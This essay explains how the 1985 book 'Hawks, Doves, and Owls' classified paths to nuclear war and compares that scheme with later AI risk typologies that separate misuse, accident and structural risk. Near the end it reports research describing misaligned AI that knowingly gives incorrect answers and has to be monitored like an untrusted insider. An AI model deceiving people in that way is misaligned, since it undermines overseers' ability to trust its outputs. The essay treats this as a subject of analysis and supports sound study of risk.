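# "Hawks, Doves, and Owls" (1985) and the classification of AI risks

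## What the 1985 Harvard book argued

*Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985) is a collection of essays on how a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might begin and how the United States could help prevent one. Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye, all of Harvard's John F. Kennedy School of Government, edited it and wrote the opening and closing chapters. The birds in the title stand for three views about the main cause of such a war. Hawks fear weakness, doves fear provocation, and owls, a category the editors added, fear that leaders will lose control of events. People who classify the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now make a similar distinction between misuse, accident and what they call structural risk.

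*Hawks, Doves, and Owls* joined a debate about numbers of weapons. In the 1984 presidential campaign, Ronald Reagan defended the largest peacetime military buildup in the country's history, while his Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, wanted a freeze on deploying new weapons. Nye (2023) recalled in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the leaders of the two superpowers held no summit until 1985, and millions of people demonstrated for a freeze. Congress meanwhile debated costly ways to protect the land-based Minuteman missiles, which a Soviet first strike might destroy.

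Both governments relied on deterrence, trying to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat is credible only if a country has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Both superpowers had this capability because each kept warheads on land, on aircraft and in submarines, and a first strike had no realistic chance of destroying them all. Nye calls the difficulty with this arrangement a usability paradox. A weapon deters only if its owner could use it, but making it readier for use increases the chance that people will lose control of it.

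Harvard's president, Derek Bok, had earlier asked five professors and a graduate student, Scott Sagan, to write *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), which drew angry replies from people who wanted the weapons abolished. The Carnegie Corporation, a grant-making foundation, also supported a longer Avoiding Nuclear War Project at the Kennedy School, and *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* was its first book.

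Allison, Carnesale and Nye (1986) argued in *The Owls' Agenda for Avoiding Nuclear War* that any plan to add or remove weapons should be judged first by how it would change the probability of nuclear war. Even if the United States finished its buildup, or both sides cut their arsenals in half, each would keep thousands of warheads and could still destroy the other's society. *Hawks, doves and owls*, Keller's review of the 1985 book, said the usual debate was a little like watching two hot rods in a game of chicken and discussing their wheelbases. For Allison, Carnesale and Nye, the larger task was to find out what else changes the probability of nuclear war.

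### Hawk, dove and owl

When the editors presented the book at Harvard in June 1985, they explained each group by the cause of war it fears. As The Harvard Crimson reported, hawks believe that war starts because a nation is too weak, while doves believe that it results from provocation. Kramnick's *How to Avoid a Nuclear War*, a report on a forum the editors held that summer, gives the corresponding remedies as "peace through strength" for hawks and arms control and accommodation for doves.

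Owls see the main danger in loss of control and in nonrational factors. The book's editors, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, traced these to "organizational routines, malfunctions of machines or of minds, misperceptions, misunderstandings and mistakes." Owls therefore think a war could start without either government choosing it. Their remedy is to strengthen the organizations that handle the weapons and the ways leaders coordinate. Carnesale, who had served on the American delegation to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, told the forum that a loss of control was more likely to lead to nuclear war than a deliberate decision to start one. This could hardly be more than an expert's judgment, since nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a nuclear war.

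The editors' position was that each bird is right about something, as Mann (1987) noted in *Hawks, Doves And Owls*, a review for Peace Magazine, although their talk of a "middle political ground" encouraged readers to see the owl as a referee between two extremists. Nye later explained how each bird can also go wrong. Hawks favor measures such as launch on warning (firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed) and letting battlefield commanders decide on nuclear use. These may strengthen deterrence, but they may also frighten an opponent into acting. Doves' proposals may look like weakness and tempt an opponent to take more risks. Owls risk what Nye calls a "frozen safety catch", presumably meaning so much caution that the deterrent no longer works when a country needs it. An owl who ignored deliberate attack would be making the dove's mistake for a different reason.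 The owls' concern with lost control adds to the older concerns rather than replacing them.

### Five paths to war

Six specialists wrote the middle chapters of the book. Five each examined one path to war, and the sixth examined the Soviet perspective. Lord Zuckerman, a former British government official, discussed each of their chapters in The New York Review of Books of August 15, 1985.

Paul Bracken of Yale wrote the chapter on accidental war, meaning war set off by a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorized act. He thought that technology and organization had made purely accidental war almost impossible, so a flock of geese on a radar screen, a failed computer chip or a deranged officer would not start one. The journalist Daniel Ford, in *The Button*, disputed this confidence in the machinery. Bracken was far more worried about crises. According to Mann's summary of the chapter,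 the chance of a panicked strike caused by misperception had been rising since the mid-1970s. Bracken was particularly concerned that a ship or submarine would sink by accident and someone would hastily conclude that the loss was part of a larger attack. He wanted a continuous channel between the American and Soviet authorities and agreed "rules of the road" for periods of intense crisis.

Readers could easily remember only the reassuring half of Bracken's chapter. Bracken complained that Zuckerman had done so, and the two argued about it in the letters column that December. Bracken wrote that the risks were minimal in peacetime but considerable once the two sides had put their nuclear forces on alert. Zuckerman replied that he had reported the chapter fairly and that the letter amounted to a "not very profound" point, that crises are more dangerous than peace. But Bracken also argued that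 people form their idea of the danger in quiet years and so grow complacent about what governments can control in a crisis. If he was right, a long record of peacetime safety is little evidence of how the same forces would behave on alert.

Richard Betts of the Brookings Institution examined surprise attack. He distinguished preventive war, in which a state strikes now because its rival will be stronger later, from preemption, in which it strikes because the rival seems about to strike. Betts thought preventive war was very unlikely because it would probably be suicidal for the attacker. He could imagine an American preemptive strike only if tension was high, the world order was moving decisively in Moscow's favor, and hitting Soviet missile silos first had some chance of limiting the retaliation. Even then, leaders would have to be certain that nuclear war was coming anyway, and Betts found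 it hard to imagine a committee coolly reaching that conclusion. He mostly recommended teaching both sides how alerts and crisis deployments work, so that their military signals would match their political aims.

In their introduction, the editors described how a war could start in Europe. An uprising breaks out in East Germany, and the authorities cannot suppress it. They call in Soviet troops, West Germans slip across the border to help, the Soviets block the roads to West Berlin, and NATO, the Western military alliance, tries to supply the city by air. The Soviets resist the airlift, and a land war follows that may turn nuclear. This is inadvertent war, which results from deliberate steps taken by people who did not intend it. Fen Hampson's chapter on Europe added other possible causes, including a loosening of the Western alliance that invited Soviet adventures and a decline in Eastern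 Europe that tempted Washington to overturn the postwar settlement. Hampson dismissed warhead tallies as "bean counts". He thought it mattered more that NATO make its intentions unambiguous, keep adequate conventional forces, and station its short-range nuclear weapons where they would not invite preemption or accidental launch.

Francis Fukuyama covered the Middle East and the Persian Gulf, a region with frequent local wars and oil that Western economies depended on. He thought past crises there had stayed limited chiefly because national leaders had been prudent. Since that prudence depended on who was in charge, he wanted better communication between Washington and Moscow. Henry Rowen covered catalytic war, in which a third party, such as a smaller state or a terrorist group, sets off a war between two powers. The contributors feared this path to war least. Rowen thought it fairly unlikely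 and saw that the superpowers had a clear common interest in avoiding it.

The sixth contributor, Stephen Meyer, studied Soviet affairs and advised the CIA and the Defense Department. He had no Soviet memoirs or public hearings to work from and put little faith in published doctrine, so he drew inferences from Soviet military plans, deployments and diplomatic conduct. Meyer found that Soviet leaders, who had watched American forces build up around their borders through the 1950s, still feared a nuclear attack out of the blue, yet kept their own forces at a lower state of alert than the American ones. No Soviet bombers stood on alert, and only a small fraction of the submarine missiles could have answered a surprise attack. Meyer concluded that Soviet leaders expected any nuclear war to grow out of a major crisis or a conventional war. He added that no Westerner could predict how they would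 react to a nuclear strike.

Together, the chapters support the owl's view more than any one of them does alone. Bracken and Betts both found their paths to nuclear war improbable in ordinary times and dangerous under extreme tension. Hampson started from a political upheaval, and Meyer thought Soviet leaders also started from one. But the chapters offer scenarios and expert estimates, with no data to settle the matter for a reader who doubts the estimates.

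### The ten-point agenda

*Hawks, Doves, and Owls* ends with ten points, each with its "dos and don'ts". In 2023, Nye listed ten headings in his own words, and reports and reviews from 1985 to 1987 confirm the substance of eight of them. The two unconfirmed headings are stronger efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and a gradual reduction in reliance on them.

Two of the points, keeping a credible nuclear deterrent and improving conventional forces, are hawkish. The editors favored modernizing the strategic triad of missiles, bombers and submarines, called for a stronger NATO, and rejected a comprehensive nuclear freeze. They also declined to endorse a pledge that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first. Mann, writing for a peace movement readership, thought their argument on this last point deserved a hearing. If a nuclear war is most likely to grow out of a conventional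 one, then a step that makes nuclear weapons less prominent but conventional war more likely could increase the risk of nuclear war. Nye later shifted somewhat, writing in 2023 that he would like to see a no-first-use policy, but that Washington should have adopted it in the 1990s, when tensions were lower.

"Hawks, Doves, and Owls" includes two recommendations that doves favor: pursuing arms control negotiations and reducing reliance on nuclear deterrence over the long term. Its points on deterrence also reflect the doves' concerns, repeatedly warning against provoking the Soviet Union.

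The other six fit the owl best, though nonproliferation could fit any of the three; it is included here because more arsenals mean more chances of accident. One is to increase crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains enough by striking first to be tempted to do so. The rest concern accidents, crises, misperceptions and ways of ending a war that has begun. For these, the book recommends putting electronic locks on submarine missiles, which had none, so that crews could fire only with presidential authorization. It also says the government should build communications that would survive a nuclear strike, guard against a "decapitation" strike on the capital, and train top officials in how the weapons systems work. It recommends that American and Soviet leaders meet regularly and install hotlines, that American forces stay out of direct combat with Soviet ones, and that nobody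 use a nuclear alert as a political signal.

Much of this required no treaty, as the editors stressed at the launch. The United States could train its own officials without Moscow's agreement. The editors also wanted to build a coalition. By Kramnick's account, Allison told an audience that people would always disagree about the freeze and about Star Wars, Reagan's missile defense plan, but could unite on actions that reduced the risk of war. The book's cover carried praise from both Senator Edward Kennedy and Fred Ikle, a leading hawk at the Pentagon. On June 11, 1985, the week after the launch, a House panel held a hearing that was published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Avoiding nuclear war* (1985).

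### What the reviewers thought

Kirkus Reviews gave the book a scathing review. Its reviewer found nothing new in the owl and called the recommendations questionable (no nuclear freeze), very obvious (hotlines) or unrealistic (a plan for ending a nuclear war). The reviewer also complained that the book left out politics, giving almost no attention to American domestic policy or the Reagan administration's attitude to nuclear weapons.

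The charge about politics is fair, and Allison's remark about uniting people explains the omission but doesn't fully excuse it. The editors left out what divided their audience because they wanted a program that both sides could support. Yet they did take sides, since rejecting a freeze and supporting modernization put them closer to Reagan than to Mondale. They have a better answer to the charge about novelty. Most people in 1985 already knew that machines fail and officials make mistakes, but the editors gave these familiar worries as much weight as weakness and provocation, and added a list of remedies.

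Zuckerman admired the specialist essays but was disappointed by the editors' own chapters. He saw little need to tell political leaders that a deterrent should be credible or that they should "expect the unexpected", and he called such advice "homilies". He wanted thresholds, which the book did not give: when a nuclear force stops being credible, how many weapons are enough, and how much a country can modernize its forces before it upsets mutual deterrence. He also doubted that anyone would consult a manual in an emergency. On October 28, 1962, he and other senior British defense officials had just sat down to discuss the Cuban missile crisis when the radio announced that Khrushchev had backed down. They had no plans for what they would have done otherwise. Zuckerman told the story to show that every crisis is different, but it also suggests that officials would benefit from some preparation.

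The editors had expected this kind of criticism. In their 1986 article they granted that some would call their basic proposition "simplistic", but they stood by it. Mann unintentionally gave them a stronger defense when he observed that both superpowers had repeatedly ignored or opposed most of the recommendations. Obvious advice can still be worth giving if governments keep acting against it. This defense does not answer the complaint about missing thresholds, because a government that accepts all ten points still does not know how much modernization is too much.

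Mann himself objected that the agenda might be too cautious. He reasoned that the more certain it is that present policy leads to nuclear war, the more radical the response it justifies, so the choice of response depends on how one estimates the danger. Nye took up a version of this argument in 2023, using a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and each year's chance is 80 percent of the last, the yearly risks (1 percent, 0.8 percent, 0.64 percent and so on) add up to about 5 percent for all time. If the chance stayed at 1 percent, the odds of at least one war would pass 60 percent within a century. Gradual reduction can therefore be enough, provided it continues. The calculation does not show that locks, hotlines and summit meetings would cut the risk by a fifth every year, and nobody has shown how to measure such a cut.

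### The 2011 reunion

On May 16, 2011, the three editors met again at the Kennedy School with Ashton Carter, then an undersecretary of defense. The Harvard Gazette's *Nuclear Threats, Then and Now* describes the discussion, which was part of a tribute to Nye by his former students and fellows. Carnesale thought a sentence from 1985 held up well: "We see no certain way to escape some reliance on nuclear deterrence." Carter thought the breakthrough had been to study the "wiring of the arsenals", the organizations and psychology behind nuclear command, as well as the arsenals themselves. He traced later work on nuclear terrorism, with its attention to people and networks, back to the book.

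Nye was more open about what the group had missed. None of them had foreseen that the Soviet Union would be gone within a decade, or that its collapse would leave nuclear materials loosely guarded. Nor had they expected terrorist groups such as al Qaeda to declare that they wanted a bomb and meant to use it. These are large gaps for an agenda built around two stable governments, and the terrorist threat bears on the path that Rowen had thought unlikely. Nye also recalled that the group had never resolved a disagreement about deep arms cuts. If the powers cut their arsenals to five weapons, or to one, the reward for cheating might grow enormously, and a crisis could become more dangerous.

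David Welch, a political scientist and former doctoral fellow with Nye who helped organize the reunion, made the boldest claim for the project's influence. He said that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev owed much of his caution on nuclear policy to his adviser Georgi Arbatov, and that Arbatov had taken part in several of the project's activities. This is possible, but Welch offered no document or testimony from the Soviet side to show that Arbatov got his views from the Harvard group or that those views caused Gorbachev's caution.

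## How war could start without a decision to start one

The owls' agenda is worth adopting only if a nuclear war could start without either government choosing one. No such war has happened, so the argument has to rely on near misses, the way nuclear forces worked, and comparisons with 1914. The argument also covers several kinds of failure that people often treat as one.

One false alarm from the Cuban missile crisis shows how an accidental war might begin. On October 25, 1962, a sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At a base in Wisconsin, the bell signaling that nuclear war had begun rang instead. Pilots had started their engines and were heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) retells the story from *The Limits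 of Safety*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan. A war that grew out of that alarm would have been accidental, because no leader had ordered anything.

Forces can bring on an inadvertent nuclear war, one that nobody intended, even if nothing malfunctions and they carry out every order correctly. The political scientist Robert Jervis defines inadvertent war more broadly, as a war the states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values. His definition would also cover a war that one side starts on purpose because it has misjudged the other.

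Barry Posen gave the classic account of how conventional fighting could lead to nuclear war. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) looked at NATO's northern flank and warned that a major conventional war could push leaders toward decisions they "neither intend nor wish to make." For example, a navy that hunts enemy submarines to protect its convoys will probably sink some that carry nuclear missiles. The other side then has fewer weapons left for retaliation and may suspect that this was the purpose of the hunt. *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) extended the analysis to air and land warfare and argued that such pressures naturally accompany conventional war. Leaders who think they are keeping a war conventional may therefore not realize that their own forces are weakening the enemy's nuclear deterrent.

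Loss of control over events can lead to either kind of war. When American forces went on alert in October 1962, one Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was waiting for a test flight scheduled before the crisis. Crews put nuclear warheads on the missiles around it. At 4 a.m. on October 26 they launched the test missile anyway, without further orders from Washington, as Arms Control Wonk (2010) recounts from Sagan's book. No equipment malfunctioned and nobody disobeyed orders, but no political leader had considered whether it was wise to test a long-range missile that week. A Soviet observer could hardly have known that it carried no warhead.

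### Bracken's mechanism

Paul Bracken argued in his chapter of the 1985 book that accidents were a minor danger in peacetime and a serious one during an alert. He explained why in a later essay, *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*. He began with single failures, which he thought the system handled well. Each new layer of warning and intelligence had added checks and authentication procedures, so an error that got past one would meet several others. He even thought the system's growing complexity had made war from a single failure much less likely over the previous 25 years.

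Several failures at once are harder to guard against, because people and machines can react to them in more ways than any designer can foresee. They are also more likely to matter in what Bracken called a tightly coupled system, where a disturbance in one part quickly spreads to the rest. A conventional army is loosely coupled, since it can lose a regiment and keep fighting. A nuclear force cannot safely ignore even one enemy submarine, which might destroy much of the bomber fleet or kill the national leadership. Both superpowers had therefore tied their weapons closely to their warning systems, with central direction and prearranged reactions.

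A false alarm could spread through the American command system and set forces in motion. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, showed a Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. According to a former member of his staff, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting about 250 missiles, then another reporting about 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing.

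Bracken blamed an operator's mistake, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, reports that software simulating an attack had somehow passed from a computer test into the live display, and that NORAD could not reproduce the failure. The second alarm came on June 3, 1980, when a NORAD computer put twos in place of the zeros in its routine messages, so SAC received warnings of 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Crews readied about a hundred B-52 bombers for takeoff, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post left its base in Hawaii. The Pentagon traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

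NORAD and other commands dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. Bracken accepted this as evidence that the checks worked in peacetime, but he worried that an alert removes some of those checks, because "that, after all, is what it means to go on alert." During an alert, headquarters also receives far more information and has less time to sort it.

An alert on one side can prompt a reaction from the other. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the East Coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft to let Moscow know it had noticed. There was no crisis at the time, and the submarines soon withdrew. In a crisis, dispersed bombers might look like bombers preparing to attack, so the Soviets would take precautions of their own, which the Americans would see as a threat in turn. After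 the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might set off such a chain reaction. A defense official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

By the end of this process, leaders may believe that war is coming whatever they do, and that their only choice is whether to strike first or second. A government that would much prefer peace to war may still prefer striking first to striking second.

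Bracken's best example of how alarms combine in a crisis is the night of November 5, 1956. Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, Soviet troops were suppressing an uprising in Hungary, and Moscow had just proposed joint military action with Washington at Suez. Four reports then arrived: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet MiG fighters over Syria, a British Canberra bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The jets turned out to be swans, and the MiGs were a smaller group escorting the Syrian president home. The bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise.

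Each report had an innocent explanation, but because they arrived together, they looked like parts of a plan. Bracken expected such coincidences to recur, since a warning system that watches more of the world will pick up more unrelated events at the same moment. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) notes that the United States had also raised the alert level of its nuclear and naval forces during the crisis. Bracken acknowledged that the White House's reaction is not fully known, so the case is better evidence of how a false impression forms than of how close it came to causing a war.

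### What a crisis does to the odds

The risk that a false alarm will start a war depends heavily on the checks between the alarm and a launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm can cause a launch only by getting past a second sensor, a duty officer and a conference of commanders, and that in peacetime each of these independently fails 1 time in 100. One false alarm in a million then gets through (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100), and 1,500 alarms carry a total risk of about 0.15 percent. Now suppose that a crisis raises each failure rate to 1 in 5, because everyone is tired, rushed and already expecting an attack. One alarm in 125 then gets through, and ten alarms carry a total risk of about 8 percent (1 − (124/125)¹⁰). With these numbers, ten alarms in a crisis carry about fifty times the risk of 1,500 in peacetime.

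Multiplying the failure rates works only if the checks fail independently. If a single cause disabled all three checks in just 1 alarm out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 1,500 peacetime alarms would get past them all would be about 78 percent. Shared causes are easy to overlook. Alan Phillips's list of mishaps, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, includes a case in which supposedly redundant lines between NORAD and SAC all ran through one relay station. A crisis is also a shared cause, since the same frightening news reaches everyone who might catch the mistake.

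The good peacetime record doesn't settle the matter either. If 1 in 1,000 alarms led to disaster, there would still be about a one in five chance of 1,500 alarms passing without one. The record is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100, but we can't use it to tell 1 in 10,000 from one in a million. A related puzzle is that a false alarm caught in time can be evidence that the safeguards work or that they are weak. Sagan has called this "the catch 22 of close calls" (quoted in a Hudson Institute paper).

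### Alerts that went further than leaders intended

Sagan (1985), in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, found that commanders had raised alerts beyond what leaders intended. In May 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates was in Paris for a summit that he expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to wreck. Around midnight on May 15 he asked for a "quiet increase in command readiness", without public notice if possible. American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale on which 5 is peacetime and 1 is war. Gates defended the order to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations (*Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960*) but conceded that "some commands went further" than he had anticipated.

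The missile crisis may be another case. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that President Kennedy had planned to raise the alert in careful steps, but the commanders of SAC and the Air Defense Command moved their forces to DEFCON 2 on October 24. They had the authority to do so without asking him. Burr and Kimball, however, describe DEFCON 2 as the Kennedy administration's own move, so the episode is weaker evidence than Gates's admission.

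In October 1969, President Nixon secretly ordered a nuclear alert to worry Moscow into helping him end the Vietnam War. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri found that officials fought or ignored some of his orders, while commanders carried out others more vigorously, in ways that suited their own organizations. The alert was only "loosely coupled" to what the president had asked for. This adds to the danger Bracken described. Alarms spread through the forces quickly and automatically, but a president's instructions do not, so a leader who wants to send a limited signal cannot be sure which signal the other side will receive. The mismatch hardly mattered in 1969 because the two countries were not in a crisis and Moscow may have thought the alert pointless.

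### Objections

Daniel Ford thought Bracken had conceded too much at the start. In *The Button*, he described a military that relied on commercial communications networks and on 1960s computers designed to analyze an attack of about fifty warheads. An officer at NORAD picked up the direct line to the White House to show him how it worked, and nobody answered. Other evidence suggests that simple safeguards were less reliable than officials implied. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, one of its two bombs began its detonation sequence. Three safety mechanisms failed, and a low-voltage switch stopped the sequence. Katzenstein adds that the same switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years.

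An accidental explosion in North Carolina would have been a catastrophe, but it would not necessarily have started a war. A dead telephone is more likely to prevent a retaliatory strike than to cause an attack. Ford's evidence is more relevant to the last step of Bracken's argument. If a first strike could cut leaders off from their forces, those leaders have a reason to fire before it lands. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution told Ford that this vulnerability left the American force "primed to go—massively." Bruce Blair (2014), a specialist in nuclear command, likewise held that neither superpower could risk absorbing an attack before retaliating.

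This may be wrong about the Soviet side. Bracken had no information about Soviet false alarms and assumed that they resembled the American ones. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the Soviet launch procedure from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In peacetime the weapons physically could not carry out a launch order. After a warning, Soviet leaders could issue a preliminary command that unblocked the system, but the General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone ordered a launch. Soviet planners expected to lose most of their land-based missiles and thought the rest would be enough, so in Podvig's view they were under no pressure to use their weapons before losing them.

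If Podvig is right, the last step of Bracken's argument applied less to Moscow than he supposed. It could still have applied to Washington, because the Soviet Union never explained these procedures to the Americans, who saw its missile program as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. A president who believed that would have felt the pressure to strike first even if the belief was false.

The dispute over 1914 is more damaging to Bracken's argument, because he took the outbreak of the First World War as his precedent. In his account, the European armies' mobilization plans meant that each order to mobilize prompted others and nobody could reverse the process. He argued that political leaders lost control even though "everything functioned the way it was supposed to." Van Evera (1984) described a belief that would explain the hurry to mobilize. Europeans expected short wars that favored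 the attacker, although machine guns, barbed wire and railroads had strengthened the defender.

Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the July crisis, disputes that the war was inadvertent. He stresses that German leaders showed no real interest in a political solution until the very end. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on his work replies that this need not mean they were set on war, because if danger makes governments compromise, each has a reason to hold out until the danger is acute. Under either reading, the Germans were not swept along by their military timetables. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* likewise describes governments that gave up the military benefits of a sudden strike to look like the defender. Germany's leaders used the Russian mobilization of July 30 to win over the socialists, and the French president kept his troops ten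 kilometers behind the border so that no stray clash would make France seem the aggressor. Historians now give more weight to German responsibility than to accident, according to The National Interest's *The Great War*.

Bracken can drop 1914 as an example and keep the mechanism, since the evidence for tight coupling comes from 1979 and 1980. But he would lose his only case in which the mechanism led to war, because in the others it started and then stopped. The July crisis of 1914 also blurs the line between deliberate and inadvertent war. Leaders sometimes raise the risk of a war they do not want in order to make the other side give way, which the strategist Thomas Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance." If such a gamble failed, the war would be inadvertent even though the leaders had chosen the risk.

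Hawks object that this attention to mishaps distracts from the enemy. John Maurer, a professor at an Air Force strategy school, argued in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent* (War on the Rocks, 2022) that crisis stability depends first on deterring "premeditated and entirely intentional attacks". On his view, measures that calm a crisis by weakening deterrence are self-defeating. He used this argument to defend land-based missiles against critics who say a president would be tempted to launch missiles in fixed silos before an attack could destroy them. Maurer replied that an attacker would have to aim several warheads at each of 400 silos, using up much of its arsenal, and that these missiles are ready at all times.

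Many owlish measures escape this objection. Training officials or protecting communications makes a deterrent more credible, which both Maurer and the 1985 book's editors thought necessary. Owlish measures conflict with deterrence over readiness. A missile that can launch within minutes helps deter a deliberate attack, but it also leaves the least time to discover that an alarm is false. Having 400 silos may persuade an enemy not to attack them, but it does not help a president whose officers mistakenly report an attack.

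## How AI risk typologies separate accident, misuse and structure

Inadvertent war can start without an aggressor or a broken machine, so it is hard to blame on anyone. People who study AI faced a similar difficulty in the late 2010s. Most divided AI risks into misuse by people and accidents caused by faulty systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that a good deal of harm fits neither category.

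Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe describe misuse risk as harm from people who use AI unethically, above all with malicious intent, for example by faking a video to disrupt politics. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. They objected that both categories consider only the last step in a causal chain, which is the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. In their view, policymakers who think this way will turn to ethical guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for the culprits. These policymakers will tend to overlook structural risk, which comes from how AI changes people's incentives and surroundings, and from how those incentives affect what people do with AI. Such harm can occur even if nobody misuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. As a historical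 example, they cited the role that railroad schedules may have played in the outbreak of war in 1914.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed asking how likely the harm would be if one person's behavior or access had been different, for example if the engineer had been more careful or the malicious user had not had the tool. If the harm would be much less likely, misuse or accident describes the problem well enough. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause lies in the situation. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

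AI can worsen the structural conditions that make harm more likely. If it helps attackers in cyberspace more than defenders, each state has more reason to break into its rivals' networks first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also included non-military harms, such as monopoly, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. Existing conditions can also contribute to harm from AI, which they illustrated with a fatal crash. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators then learned that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting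 the unit.

The Uber case also shows that the test is ambiguous. A single engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the victim, so on a literal reading the crash was an ordinary accident. It was structural only if the test is about the level of risk over time, because another engineer with the same worries would probably have turned the brake off too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the level of risk, so they presumably meant the second reading. Classifying the crash then requires guessing what other people would have done.

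### Beside the 1985 scheme

The AI classes correspond roughly to the paths to war in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*. Deliberate attack corresponds to misuse, since in both someone intends the harm and the natural remedy is to deter that person or deny them the means. War by malfunction or false alarm corresponds to accident. Inadvertent war corresponds to structural risk, because each side may act sensibly given its fears and still help cause an outcome nobody wanted. The owl category therefore covers both accident and structural risk.

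The 1985 paths and the AI classes match only roughly, partly because the 1985 contributors began with a single outcome, nuclear war between the superpowers, and looked for routes to it. The AI classes are kinds of cause, and the resulting harm may be a car crash, a monopoly or a war. Rowen could say that catalytic war was less likely than the other paths, but nobody can compare the likelihood of misuse and accident without first specifying the harm.

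The two schemes also classify some cases differently. An officer who fires a missile without orders starts an accidental war in the 1985 scheme, which classifies wars by whether national leaders chose them. In the AI scheme, the same act is clearly misuse, because the officer meant to do harm. Betts treated preemption as a form of surprise attack, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example of structural risk is a defensively minded state that escalates first because it thinks its nuclear forces are no longer safe. Catalytic war has no single counterpart in the AI scheme, since the third party's actions are misuse but the two states it sets against each other face a structural risk.

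There is no evidence that one scheme came from the other. In their 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention neither the 1985 book nor its editors, and a web search found no writing on AI risk that cites the book. One search is weak evidence, particularly for work on military AI and escalation, which would have the most reason to cite a book about nuclear crises. It seems more likely that the two schemes drew on common sources. Bracken used the mobilizations of 1914, a stock example in political science, and so did Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

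### How later schemes redraw the lines

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) divides the sources of catastrophic AI risk into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The organizational category covers danger from a developer's own safety culture. Two more recent schemes have no such category.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches highly skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It keeps misuse and structural risk but divides accidents into misalignment and mistakes, according to what the AI system knows. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are incorrect.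 In a mistake, the system does not know that it is causing harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "know" broadly enough to include a bias the system has learned as a kind of instinct.

The paper separates mistakes from misalignment because the remedies differ. Ordinary testing can catch most mistakes, whereas developers may have to monitor a misaligned system as they would an untrusted insider. The paper leaves out mistakes because severe ones are unlikely, and structural risks because they often call for new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply alone. Its definition of structural risk is narrower than the 2019 definition because it excludes any harm that a change in one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. By that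 standard the Uber crash was not structural, because a working brake would have prevented it.

Separating misuse from misalignment helps show that a remedy for one can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want will also do so for people who want to cause great harm. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. This tension resembles Nye's usability paradox about nuclear weapons.

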